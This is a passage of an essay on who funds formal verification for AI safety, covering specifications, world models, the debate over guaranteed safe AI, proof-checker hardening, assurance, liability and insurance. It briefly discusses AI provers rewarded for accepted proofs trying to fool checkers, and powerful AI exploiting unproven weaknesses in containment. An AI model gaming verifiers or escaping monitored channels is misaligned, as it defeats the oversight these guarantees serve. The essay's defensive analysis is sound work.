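Cryptographic libraries are a common target for verification. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* cites HACL* as evidence that a verified library can also be fast enough for practical use, and Apple has verified one of its own. Specifying these libraries takes relatively little work because a published standard normally defines exactly what a cipher must compute, though engineers still have to translate the standard into a formal specification.

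Specification-driven development aims at a broader market. Kiro, AWS's coding tool, turns a developer's request into written requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks, and finally code. SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026) reports that in May 2026 AWS added an engine that looks for problems in the requirements before any code is written. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* makes the sales pitch that vague specifications waste money, because developers discover the problem only after paying a model to write the wrong program. Most of these requirements are structured English backed by tests, which puts them closer to the start of Lahiri's range than to a logical contract. Pramaana Labs sells something more complete, and is translating tax law and clinical protocols into a formal language.

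Funders also support research on general methods. Agarwal and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, DARPA, Amazon and the Beneficial AI Foundation, among others. Claimcheck began at a hackathon that Anthropic supported, and several of its developers held fellowships from Apart Research, an AI safety organization. So several groups, including safety funders, already pay for tools that help people specify ordinary software. A grant for another such tool might still be useful, but companies have good reasons to build one without it.

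### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose that when the water tank's valve shuts, the water runs into a ditch instead and floods the neighbour's cellar. The proof that the tank never overflows is still valid, and the owner has no complaint. The neighbour would have wanted a different rule, such as that the water in the ditch never rises above half a metre. An engineer could write that rule in an afternoon, but the owner has little reason to order it, and the neighbour has no contract with the people who program the valve.

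If the engineer does add the rule, a heavy enough storm may make it impossible to keep both the tank and the ditch below their limits. A prover can show that no controller satisfies both rules, but somebody has to decide whose property floods. Elicitation is harder when a specification affects several people. TiCoder can use the user's answers to settle an ambiguity, but the owner and the neighbour would answer differently, and it would be odd to let the owner decide alone just because the owner is paying.

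Anyone can copy a published specification, but the Aave contracts suggest that this is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a customer. Certora publishes the rules Aave paid for, so rival lending services can read them, yet Aave has kept paying. The rules fit Aave's own code, and preventing one large theft may be worth more to Aave than the whole contract. Copying becomes a serious obstacle when the benefit is spread so widely that no single buyer gains enough to cover the cost.

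These two obstacles, a missing customer and a thinly spread benefit, affect different specifications to different degrees.

The owner of a payment system loses money when it fails, and knows roughly what failure looks like. *Certora and Aave reveal security framework behind Aave V4*, a press release, lists the guarantees that Certora verified for the lending service, including the conservation of assets, the rules for collateral and the correctness of liquidations. One would expect an owner and its depositors to want those rules, so a safety grant to write them would achieve very little.

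Thousands of companies use the same network protocols to exchange internet messages, and each gains from a correct specification whether or not it helped pay for it. In the earlier example, none of the hundred hospitals gained enough to pay for a shared specification alone, but a single company might carry a fifth of a protocol's traffic. If the specification costs 15 units and is worth 100 in total, that company receives 20 units of the benefit, so it profits from writing the specification even though everyone else gets it for free.

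Something like this has happened with internet standards. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system he and his colleagues built to turn the English text of these standards into formal specifications, from which a compiler generates correct parsers. It has produced parsers for 20 formats, including those of DNS, which looks up internet addresses. This was a relatively easy case, because the existing standards already settled much of what the specifications had to say, and a parser deals only with the form of a message. The problem with shared specifications can also be duplication rather than neglect. Galois complains of dozens of incompatible formal models of how C programs, memory and concurrency behave. Many groups evidently found money to build their own models, though a common one would have saved most of them the work.

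**An AI agent that must not cause serious harm.** The company that runs the agent gains something from a good specification because it wants to avoid scandals and lawsuits. But most of the benefit goes to people who never deal with the company and may not know the agent exists, and a rival could adopt the specification as soon as it appeared. Both obstacles are most severe in this case, and no one is in the position of Aave, which could lose its own depositors' money if a single rule were broken.

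### Missing knowledge or missing customers

Another possible explanation for the gap is that companies would pay for a specification of serious harm, but nobody sells one because nobody knows how to write it. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean even for a machine learning pipeline, which is fairly ordinary software.

The rule is hard to specify. Suppose it requires an agent to act so that nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. This is too strong, because an agent that books a passenger on a flight that crashes has broken the rule, though no sensible person would blame it. It is also too weak, because an agent that empties a pension fund may have kept it. An agent that never does anything satisfies it perfectly, just as the sorting program that returns an empty list satisfies its specification. Any improvement has to settle what counts as harm, when an agent has caused it, and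 how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about all of these.

The explanation is therefore partly right, because a funder can't order this specification for a fixed price the way Aave ordered its rules. But not knowing how to build something isn't usually enough on its own to keep investors away. They put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI provers before anyone knew how to build a very good one. They could measure progress reliably, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. Nothing comparable exists for a specification of harm, so neither investors nor customers could tell a good one from a bad one.

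The ditch also shows that a rule can go unwritten when everybody knows how to write it. Rules for AI agents include some that are equally simple:

| Rule for the agent | Can people write it now? | Who loses if the agent breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $500 a day | Yes | The company that runs the agent |
| Connect only to addresses on a list | Yes | The company, and the owners of whatever the agent attacks |
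| Send at most ten requests a minute to any outside website | Yes | Mostly the website's owner |
| Cause no serious harm | No | Potentially anyone |

The limit on requests is useful for comparing the explanations because it is as easy to write as the spending limit but mainly protects outsiders. If companies verify spending limits but not request limits, the missing customer explains much of the gap. If they verify both, the main obstacle to a rule about serious harm is probably that nobody can write it. A funder could learn a good deal from a cheap survey of which rules companies verify for their agents.

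The two explanations call for different grants. For simple rules that protect outsiders, somebody only needs to write them, publish them and prove that the software around an agent enforces them. For vaguer harms, it makes more sense to pay for a way of measuring progress. Agarwal and colleagues' method suggests one. A charity could collect records of what agents did, ask a broad group of people which actions were acceptable, and pay others to invent awkward cases, as Codeforces contestants do. A proposed specification would then have to accept the acceptable actions and reject the rest. Whoever wrote it would at least find out where it fails, and companies might start competing on the results.

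Such a collection could test only what appears in the records. A record can show that an agent sent instructions to a laboratory, but whether anyone was harmed depends on what the laboratory did with them.

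## World models: whether the missing part can be built and who would pay

Proving that an AI agent follows a rule against harming people requires a world model that connects its actions to their consequences, which often occur far from the computer it runs on. If nobody knows how to build such a model, that would explain why this work gets so little money, and it would also be a reason not to give it more.

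### What a world model must contain

Every world model needs dynamics, which are rules for how a situation changes, including in response to the AI system's actions. In the water tank example, the dynamics are the rules for how the inflow and the valve affect the water level.

The model also has to represent more than one kind of uncertainty. The valve's manufacturer may have tested thousands of valves and know how often they fail, but nobody has comparable data on the worst storm of the next decade. Economists call the second kind, where no probability is defensible, Knightian uncertainty.

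A model can handle both kinds by using a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. In its 2024 call for proposals on the theory of world models, ARIA defines correctness this way. If M is the set of models that people consider possible and ε is the risk that society accepts, then

P(harm according to m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

In the first section, a 0.5% yearly chance of excessive inflow and a 0.2% chance of a faulty valve or gauge gave an overflow risk of at most 0.7%. If the hydrologist will only commit to a range of 0.3% to 1.2% for the chance of excessive inflow, the proof can only guarantee that the overflow risk is at most 1.4%. The tank then fails a 1% limit that it would have met with the single estimate.

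Someone also has to define the range of conditions that the model covers. The tank's model allows any inflow up to 0.1 m a minute and doesn't predict which one will occur. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows everything that can happen and probably much that can't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction can be accurate without being exact, and a guarantee needs only accuracy. Nora Ammann now directs ARIA's programme.

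An overly cautious model can make the controller useless, though. The controller's threshold T and the fastest rise r must satisfy T + 2r ≤ 2, so if an engineer allows for a rise of 1 m a minute, the threshold is zero and the valve must stay shut whatever the gauge reads. The resulting theorem is true, but it shows only that the tank won't overflow if nobody fills it.

The system needs a monitor that compares observations with the model, because real conditions can fall outside the covered range. Suppose the monitor starts closing the valve when the level rises by more than 0.1 m between readings, and a storm raises the level by 0.3 m a minute. Starting from 1 m, the original controller would read 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 m before it acted, and the level would reach 2.2 m. With the monitor, the valve starts closing at 1.3 m and the level peaks at 1.6 m. But if the storm arrives when the level is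 1.7 m, the level reaches the limit by the next reading. The monitor can prevent an overflow in this storm only if the level starts below 1.4 m.

### Why one modelling language is not enough

Engineers and scientists already have many languages for describing how things change. Each is good at part of the job:

| Modelling language | What it could describe in the tank example |
|---|---|
| Differential equations | The level rising smoothly with the inflow |
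| Markov processes | A valve that has a fixed chance of failing each day |
| Petri nets | Several broken valves waiting for the same repair crew |
| Hybrid automata | A level that changes smoothly while the valve switches between open and shut |
| Probabilistic graphical models | How rain, soil and blocked drains combine to cause heavy inflow |

A real waterworks has all of these features and may also have a neural network that chooses the valve settings. ARIA argues in its 2026 thesis that building its tools around any one of these languages would limit what people could use the tools for. People who work in one language often don't know the concepts of another, which the 2024 call treats as part of the problem.

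ARIA therefore wants a common framework in which specialists can define their own languages and connect the resulting models. One kind of connection feeds one model's output into another, as when a weather model supplies the rainfall for a model of the drains. Another lets a system switch between modes, such as normal running and repair. A third runs two models side by side and requires them to agree where they meet. The framework should also let people prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. A theorem proved for the simple model of a tank would then also hold for a detailed model with waves and turbulence.

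ARIA is betting that category theory, a very general mathematics of how things relate and combine, can supply this framework. It hopes for something like Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. The budget was modest for such an ambitious goal. In its 2024 call, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and estimated £1.9 million for the second, together about a fortieth of what investors have put into Harmonic. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, on subjects ranging from Petri nets to certificates for neural networks.

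Even the framework's goals are limited. The 2024 call is for a language that can handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. AlphaProof's network has 30 times as many parameters and is small by current standards.

All the theory work is to be open source, and it is the kind of basic research that Arrow expected firms to neglect. The programme ends in 2027, and ARIA's thesis still lists how to maintain the tools afterwards as an open question.

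### Modelling one supply chain

Even a perfect language contains no facts about the world. ARIA has also paid people to collect facts, in a project on medicine supply chains called SAILS. HASH, a venture-backed software startup, leads the project and works with computer scientists at the University of Oxford. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists the processes the team set out to model, such as deciding how much safety stock to hold and what to do when a shipment gets too warm.

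The team began by interviewing people, more than 35 of them by the end of April (Pickering 2025, *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*). By the end of the year, it had held over 100 interviews with more than 80 professionals at more than 40 companies (HASH, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*).

It needed so many because company records leave out much of how these supply chains work. Planners weigh risks in their heads, settle disagreements in meetings, and correct the planning software by hand when they know a forecast runs high in some country or the COVID years have distorted it. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with two of the startup's executives, founder Dei Vilkinsons says that a process that seems to have 10 steps may have 50, along with 20 branches and several escalation policies. His co-lead Ciaran Morinan adds that two people could take a while to notice they meant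 different things by "model" or "specification".

HASH writes its models as Petri nets, which consist of places, tokens that sit in them, and transitions that move the tokens. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a lorry, a customs shed, a cold store and a quarantine area. In a notebook published by the research lab Ink & Switch, Vilkinsons describes an extended version in which each token also carries quantities that change continuously and partly at random. The model can then include the batch's drifting temperature as well as its move from lorry to customs shed.

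To see what such a model can prove, suppose a vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. A batch reaches customs at 5 °C and warms by at most 0.5 °C an hour, so it is safe for six hours. If at most 1% of customs clearances take longer than that, the chance of losing the batch at customs is at most 1%. If moving the batch to a cold store takes an hour, and it keeps warming on the way, the controller must give the order within five hours of the batch's arrival.

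The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers come from different people. The packaging supplier has to measure the warming rate, and somebody has to collect clearance times, which HASH found vary widely between countries. A full model also needs weather forecasts, alternative routes, the product's heat tolerance and the location of replacement stock. Getting usable data was the most consistent barrier in the project, and some suppliers can't or won't share theirs. HASH has generated synthetic data for its prototypes but acknowledges that only real data can show whether a solution fits a particular company.

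One of HASH's safety rules for this case is that the system must always correctly detect a temperature excursion. No proof can guarantee this if a thermometer is broken, so the model must also include an assumption about how often thermometers fail.

After a year, the team had a library of supply-chain processes, mathematical models of them and a list of promising applications, and planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. HASH describes six steps from there to automated decisions, starting with merging a company's scattered data. So it took a year of expert work on one industry before anyone could try a guarantee in practice. ARIA has since dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the existing projects continued.

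Drug companies have a strong financial reason to want this to work. HASH cites an estimate that temperature excursions cost the industry more than $35 billion a year. Avoiding even 1% of that would save $350 million a year, over four times the budget of ARIA's whole programme. Yet HASH gives its platform to pilot partners for free, partly because many companies have messy data and little experience with AI. Some of those it interviewed used AI only for small tasks such as drafting minutes. Customers will probably pay for the next model themselves once a pilot has clearly worked. Before then, nobody can show them a working example, so a grant is much more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

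### Models that companies already pay for

Manufacturers have paid for models of their own products for decades. Control engineers model a boiler before they connect a controller to it, and aircraft makers simulate a wing before they build it. Chip companies do the same because a software update can't fix a fault in silicon. Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out in a comment under Ammann's post that semiconductor specialists write design rules that give strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended. In effect, those rules are a cautious model of the factory and the physics.

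A safety funder has little to add to such models, except where they leave out effects on other people. The owner of the tank will pay for a model of the valve, but that model won't cover what happens to the neighbour's cellar.

Technology companies also spend heavily on a different kind of world model, neural networks that learn from video and other recordings to predict what happens next. In January 2025, Nvidia released Cosmos, a family of these models for developing robots and self-driving cars. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that users can move around in. In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3 that can show its driving software rare events, such as a tornado.

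Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why a learned world model can't simply replace an explicit one. Learned models can predict very well, but they usually don't contain the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits that an engineer needs to determine whether a self-driving car's safety argument still holds in fog.

Zou, a researcher at the University of York, also distinguishes predicting what will happen from working out what would happen if somebody changed something. For example, the tank's valve is usually shut when the tank is nearly full, so a network trained on the tank's records would learn to associate a shut valve with high water. That association is good for prediction, but anyone who used it to choose actions might open the valve to lower the water level, which would let in more water. ARIA wants specifications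 that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but past records rarely show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

A learned simulator could still become part of a guarantee if someone bounded its errors. Suppose the simulator predicts that the level will rise by at most 0.1 m a minute, and an engineer can show that under stated conditions its predictions are never more than 0.02 m too low. The threshold T must then satisfy T + 2 × 0.12 ≤ 2, so it can be at most 1.76 m instead of 1.8 m. But developers usually measure average error on test data, which is little help in predicting the error during a storm unlike any in the data.

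Commercial spending on learned simulators therefore makes it more valuable to work out where they are reliable, but it funds little of that work. The simulators may also help people build explicit models by generating strange situations that the modelers forgot.

### Whether the work is simply too hard

80,000 Hours' warning about neglected fields applies here, because other funders may have stayed away for a good reason. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesizer can't produce smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no new threat. If such proofs were remotely practical, he reasons, everyone could name several.

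Part of this argument is out of date. In 2024 people could still blame the missing guarantees on how much work proofs took, which has since fallen sharply. But Dickson's main explanation is that the models are missing, and his best example is the self-driving car. Companies have invested heavily in these cars and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers use formal methods only to check properties of the approximate models inside the car.

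He describes several obstacles, beginning with the gap between proofs and physical objects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the result covered only faults within the software. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50%, and attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

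Many of the threats that worry people most are also far too complex to simulate. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce over a million petabytes.

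Zac Hatfield-Dodds also chose biology as his hard case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He was responding to a paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, which he took to propose that DNA synthesizers should verify that whatever they make is safe for humans. He said this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't yet know what all the DNA and RNA in the human body does, and the calculations would have to include quantum chemistry.

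### The replies

Ammann replies to both critics that a guarantee doesn't require an exact simulation of a body. The model can leave most things unspecified, provided that it never rules out something that could happen. She also suggests verifying an AI system's actions only a short time ahead. For example, a controller can predict a vaccine's temperature more precisely over the next six hours than over the whole journey to the hospital.

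Dickson also describes his opponents as hoping for a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the position paper doesn't require this, since a safety specification can include a probability of harm. The correction is fair, though Dickson had anticipated some of it. He calls rough estimates of failure rates a much more reasonable goal, but considers an estimated 1% chance of producing a pathogen much less interesting than a guarantee that it can't happen.

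It is hard to build a world model that covers everything that could happen and is still precise enough to be useful. A commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that people can do this for interesting safety properties. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Suppose a chatbot must never persuade someone to do something terrible. The only obviously sound model of its users is that any person may do anything after reading any text. Under that model, the only chatbot anyone can prove safe is one that never answers.

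Omohundro's reply on DNA avoids the biology instead of trying to model it. He writes that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that judges whether a sequence is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesizer would block everything else. If L is the list, the property to prove is that

the machine makes a sequence s only if s is in L.

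This version needs a model of a computer, a synthesizer and the ways an attacker might tamper with them, but not a model of the human body. Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply to it.

But the board still has to judge whether each new sequence is dangerous, using the same incomplete science. It will have to do so often, because a gene of 1,000 bases has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², and a list of approved sequences will leave out nearly all of them, including most of what researchers want to try next. A list of forbidden pathogens would get in the way less, but it would let through any danger that nobody had thought to list. The proof guarantees that the machine follows the board's decisions, so its safety depends on how good those decisions are.

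Omohundro also argues that formal methods are underrated because powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness that nobody has ruled out by proof. That may be right, but it concerns the work's importance and leaves open whether anyone can do it. The critical commenter complains of this pattern, in which advocates choose well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility but talk about AI in general when they discuss importance, though the commenter grants that these are often different people.

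### What each side concedes

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their talks and posts suggest. Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches. Dickson accepts that it can remove bugs from a lander's software. Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, but not that it will definitely succeed or that it would solve every risk from AI. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying the networks behind current language models is probably impractical. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI sees it as a few layers of protection among others, and therefore thinks "guaranteed" is a misnomer.

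They also disagree more about how to describe the whole field than about particular domains. Both sides expect models to work for machines, whose designers chose the parts and can replace any that behave unpredictably. Neither has shown how to model a chatbot's effect on its readers. Systems like the vaccine supply chain fall in between, because people designed them but they also include weather, customs officers and habits that nobody wrote down. ARIA's own thesis says that people may have to verify that scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the economy, are consistent instead of correct.

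The critical commenter called the whole agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. One of those projects, SAILS, has since produced models and gained industrial partners, which counts against the vaporware charge. But HASH's 2025 report describes no deployed AI controller with a proven safety guarantee, and such evidence may take longer without the second round of funding for physical applications.

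Dickson's economic argument also has a gap, because he assumes that someone would pay for any valuable, practical guarantee. That is reasonable for drones, whose makers have customers to reassure. It is less convincing for a DNA synthesizer that can't make smallpox, because most of the people it protects aren't customers, and its manufacturer might lose sales to a rival whose machines have fewer restrictions. So the absence of a proven gatekeeper is weak evidence that one is impossible.

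That gatekeeper is a better candidate for safety funding than a model of the human body or a better model of a boiler, because engineers could plausibly model the machine now and the people who would benefit have no contract with its manufacturer. The software around an AI agent is similar. A model of what the agent can send, and through which channels, describes computers and leaves out what people do with the messages.

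## Assurance: who needs evidence that others can trust

Suppose a laboratory models the software around an AI agent and proves that the agent can send messages only through one monitored channel. Its engineers ran the proof checker themselves and saw it accept the proof. An insurer, a regulator or a hospital that wants to rely on the theorem has to be convinced of several other things:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
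- The program in the proof is the one on the laboratory's machines.
- The assumptions in the world model are true.
- All of this will still hold after the next update.

They may also have to be convinced without reading the code, which the laboratory will probably want to keep secret.

ARIA observes in its 2026 thesis that a proof is valuable only to the extent that people are willing to act on it. Its examples include a team that builds on a component another team verified, and a regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

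### Authors who want to fool the checker

Nobody designed proof assistants to resist an author who wants a false claim accepted. Most users were checking their own work and had nothing to gain by cheating. That changes when a company is paid for each accepted proof, or when an AI prover has been trained with rewards for accepted proofs.

The Lean manual describes four checks for increasingly suspicious readers:

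| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the proof of this theorem | Gaps in earlier results that the theorem uses |
| Printing the axioms | Finds those gaps, added axioms, and answers taken from compiled code | A hostile program can insert theorems that the kernel never saw |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Corrupt stored files, or code that changes what the statement means |
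| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy | A hole in the sandbox, a bug in the kernel, or a mistake in the trusted copy |

The sandbox matters because building a Lean file can run any code its author put there. A malicious library can take over the reader's computer during the build, and then no later check on that computer can be trusted.

Comparator's entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists some conditions that are easy to break. Users have to control or trust every library that their statement imports. They also must not have compiled the submitted proof beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the trusted statement. A regulator's engineer who first opens the file to see whether it works may already have invalidated the test.

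The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, built the proof-checking tool comparator. In December 2025, Rute asked on Lean's forum whether anybody was using it and called it a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Since then, EasyProver, built mostly by Amazon, has used it to check its proofs. Axiom offers it to customers as a slower, more thorough alternative to the company's own check, but only for an old version of Lean (Axiom, *comparator* documentation).

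This is decent evidence that companies want a hardened checker and will spend engineering time deploying one. It is weaker evidence that they fund the shared tool itself, which Axiom describes as third-party. But they have a good reason to fund it, because every company that sells Lean proofs would lose its product if customers stopped trusting Lean. Checker hardening is therefore probably the part of assurance that least needs safety funding.

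### Whether the proof is about the right program

Even a proof checker that works correctly can accept a proof about code other than the code that runs. Lean, for example, lets a programmer attach a replacement to a function, usually because the replacement is faster. Proofs then refer to the original function, but the compiled program runs the replacement.

A replacement that raised the water tank's threshold to 1.9 m would do the same harm as the technician did by installing the older program. Printing the axioms would not reveal the replacement, because the proof never used compiled code. SafeVerify is another tool for checking submitted proofs. Its developers write on Reservoir that such replacements are difficult to catch in the files the tool reads, and they suggest searching the source code instead.

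Most software depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, and different groups have verified different layers. Galois, a formal methods company, argues that these verified systems are isolated from each other. Proofs combine well within one carefully engineered set of tools, but rarely across different sets.

To see why, suppose engineers prove a C program correct using a mathematical model A of the C language, and another group verifies a compiler using a model B. The two theorems are:

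1. Every behaviour of the program under A satisfies the specification.
2. Every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source program under B.

To conclude that the compiled program satisfies the specification, somebody also has to show that

every behaviour of the program under B is a behaviour under A.

If A and B are the same model, nothing more needs to be proved. VST, a tool for verifying C programs, ensures this by using the model of C from the verified compiler CompCert. If the models differ, the missing statement may be false.

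For example, the controller might store its count of litres as a whole number and shut the valve if total + 1 < total, which would be true only if adding 1 took the count past the largest number the machine can store. In model A, the count wraps around to a negative number, so the test works. The C standard leaves the result of this overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test. If model B allows this, the valve stays open even though both groups have proved true theorems.

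Galois proposes a single extensible model for each major language, compilers that carry checked guarantees and perform as well as today's, and common foundations for verification tools. A common model would reduce the number of bridges needed to connect 24 incompatible models from 24 × 23 / 2 = 276, one for each pair, to 24. But it would have to cover all the odd behaviour that real software depends on, and researchers often built separate models so they could leave some of it out.

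Galois would be a natural contractor for this work, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising. But AI provers should make the work much cheaper, because a bridge between two models is a theorem with a fairly clear statement. It may be harder to get people to give up their own models and pay for one that their rivals can also use.

Some evidence suggests that verified components can remain useful inside a larger machine. In HACMS, a DARPA programme, teams put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. ARIA reports that the components withstood sustained attempts by specialists to break in. An insurer can understand that result without being able to read a proof.

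### Assumptions, secrets and legitimacy

As AI does more of the proving, people who rely on a proof mainly need to trust its specification and assumptions. ARIA therefore wants tools that show auditors the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions behind a guarantee. Small doubts about many assumptions add up. If a guarantee depends on 40 independent assumptions and the auditor is 99% sure of each, the chance that they all hold is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

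An auditor also needs something to inspect, which is awkward if the laboratory's code is confidential. ARIA names zero-knowledge proofs as a possible starting point. These are cryptographic methods that convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In this case, the statement could be:

"I know a program P and a proof q such that P has the fingerprint h, and the checker accepts q as a proof that P satisfies the specification S in the world model W."

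The fingerprint is a short number computed from the program in a way that makes it infeasible to find a different program with the same fingerprint. Outsiders see h, S and W but neither the program nor the proof. They still have to confirm that the laboratory's machines are running a program with the fingerprint h. Confidential computing, which ARIA also mentions, can help. A chip runs the program in a sealed area and signs a record of what it loaded, so outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the laboratory.

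The world model W can't be secret from everyone, because a laboratory could then choose a W that leaves out its network cable and still get a valid certificate. But an accurate W for a sandbox describes how its machines are connected, which a laboratory has good reason to hide from attackers. The conventional solution is for an auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, read W, and publish a verdict. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor, as they already do with company accounts. ARIA thinks the cryptographic methods need more research before they suit proofs of this size and kind, and for a few large laboratories an auditor may be good enough.

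People can still have a legitimate complaint about a sound certificate. If it guarantees that the chance of flooding is at most 1% a year, the neighbour with the cellar may ask who agreed to 1%. ARIA wants procedures for the people affected to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and institutions where they can contest the decision later. It treats this as a question for social science as well as mathematics. Commercial customers have little reason to pay for this work, as with the rule about the ditch.

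### Keeping a guarantee up to date

Each proof applies to one version of a program. ARIA is funding a database for formal work that would accept a change only if it came with the necessary proof, and would recheck only what the change affected. If an engineer raised the tank's threshold to 1.85 m, the database would reject the change, because 1.85 + 0.2 is more than 2 and no valid proof could accompany it.

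AI provers have made most of this upkeep cheap. The VeriContest run cost an average of $1.35 per theorem. At that price, redoing 200 small proofs every week would cost about $14,000 a year, a minor expense for a company that employs even one engineer.

Changes outside the program can also void the guarantee. The waterworks might fit a slower valve, or a new car park upstream might send rain into the drains faster. The proof would still pass every check, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A useful certificate therefore needs to list the events that void it, and someone needs a duty to watch for them. Bugs in the checker also create work. After Trail of Bits' discovery, anyone who had relied on an older Lean proof needed to find out whether it used compiled code. They can check quickly if the supplier kept the files, but they can't check at all if the supplier went bankrupt and kept nothing.

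### Losses larger than the company

A company will pay for all of this if it expects to lose more without it. But that calculation leaves out some of the harm from very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, works through an example from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball values Anthropic at $800 billion and imagines that somebody uses one of its models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic would be insolvent long before it had paid for all the damage, so Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if avoiding them is costly today.

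Baker agrees about the structure but thinks "little" is too vague. He assumes that a hypothetical company of this size is effectively bankrupt once it owes $400 billion, since much of its market value would vanish in the crisis. Suppose the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Then

society's expected loss = $5 trillion / 10,000 = $500 million,

company's expected loss = $400 billion / 10,000 = $40 million.

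So the company has 8% of the incentive society would want it to have. That doesn't mean it will spend 8% of the right amount, because the first precautions usually do the most good. Baker's figures fit a curve on which every $20 million spent divides the probability of the attack by ten. On that curve, another dollar of precautions saves less than a dollar once the expected loss falls below $20 million / ln 10, or about $8.7 million.

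Counting only its own losses, the company reaches that point after spending $13.3 million, about 38% of the $35.2 million it should spend given society's losses. When it stops, society's expected loss is still about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which doesn't fit his other figures.) Spending about $22 million more on precautions would have prevented $100 million of expected damage.

The result depends on how effective the extra spending is. Baker considers the possibility that precautions forced on a company are half as effective per dollar as those it chooses. On the same curve, total spending should then rise to about $45 million, leaving about $17 million of expected loss. Society would still be far better off than under the company's own choice.

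Baker also credits AI companies with doing more for safety than a narrow calculation would predict, because founders and employees don't want to cause a catastrophe, whatever their liability. But a company that wants to be safe can still skimp on assurance, since its staff already believe in their precautions and the evidence is mainly for outsiders.

### Rivals and insurers as customers

Legal writers use the term "judgment-proof problem" for cases where a company can't pay for all the damage it causes. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what one of them can pay. The proposal is modeled on the associations through which US insurers cover each other's failures. The article predicts that the companies would then monitor each other.

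Suppose there are five companies like Baker's, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion attack. A company's expected loss from its own attack is still $40 million, because it still can't pay more than $400 billion. But under the law it also loses everything if any of the other four causes an attack, which adds $160 million. It would then care a great deal about its rivals' sandboxes, but its rivals would not want to show it their code, so certificates that outsiders can check would be worth paying for. The obvious objection to the law is that one careless company could bankrupt four careful ones, and the careful ones will probably lobby against it.

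Insurers also create demand for assurance. Suppose the water tank could do $1 million of damage to neighbouring houses. If an audited proof shows that the chance of an overflow is at most 0.7% per year, an insurer can cover the expected damage by charging $7,000 a year. Without the proof, the insurer might guess 3% and charge $30,000. The owner should then be willing to pay up to $23,000 a year for assurance, even though it is the neighbours who benefit from fewer floods.

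The AI insurance market is young. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes some major insurers excluding AI risks from their policies while specialist insurers and startups enter the market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the companies in this market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems and speed up work on risk standards that auditors can check, so that insurers can base prices on more than guesswork.

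Insurance doesn't solve the problem of very large losses, because insurers also can't pay more than they own. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop would compensate victims, but it wouldn't raise the 8% unless the government charged companies according to their risk, which would again require evidence that outsiders can trust.

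### What the new audit laws ask for

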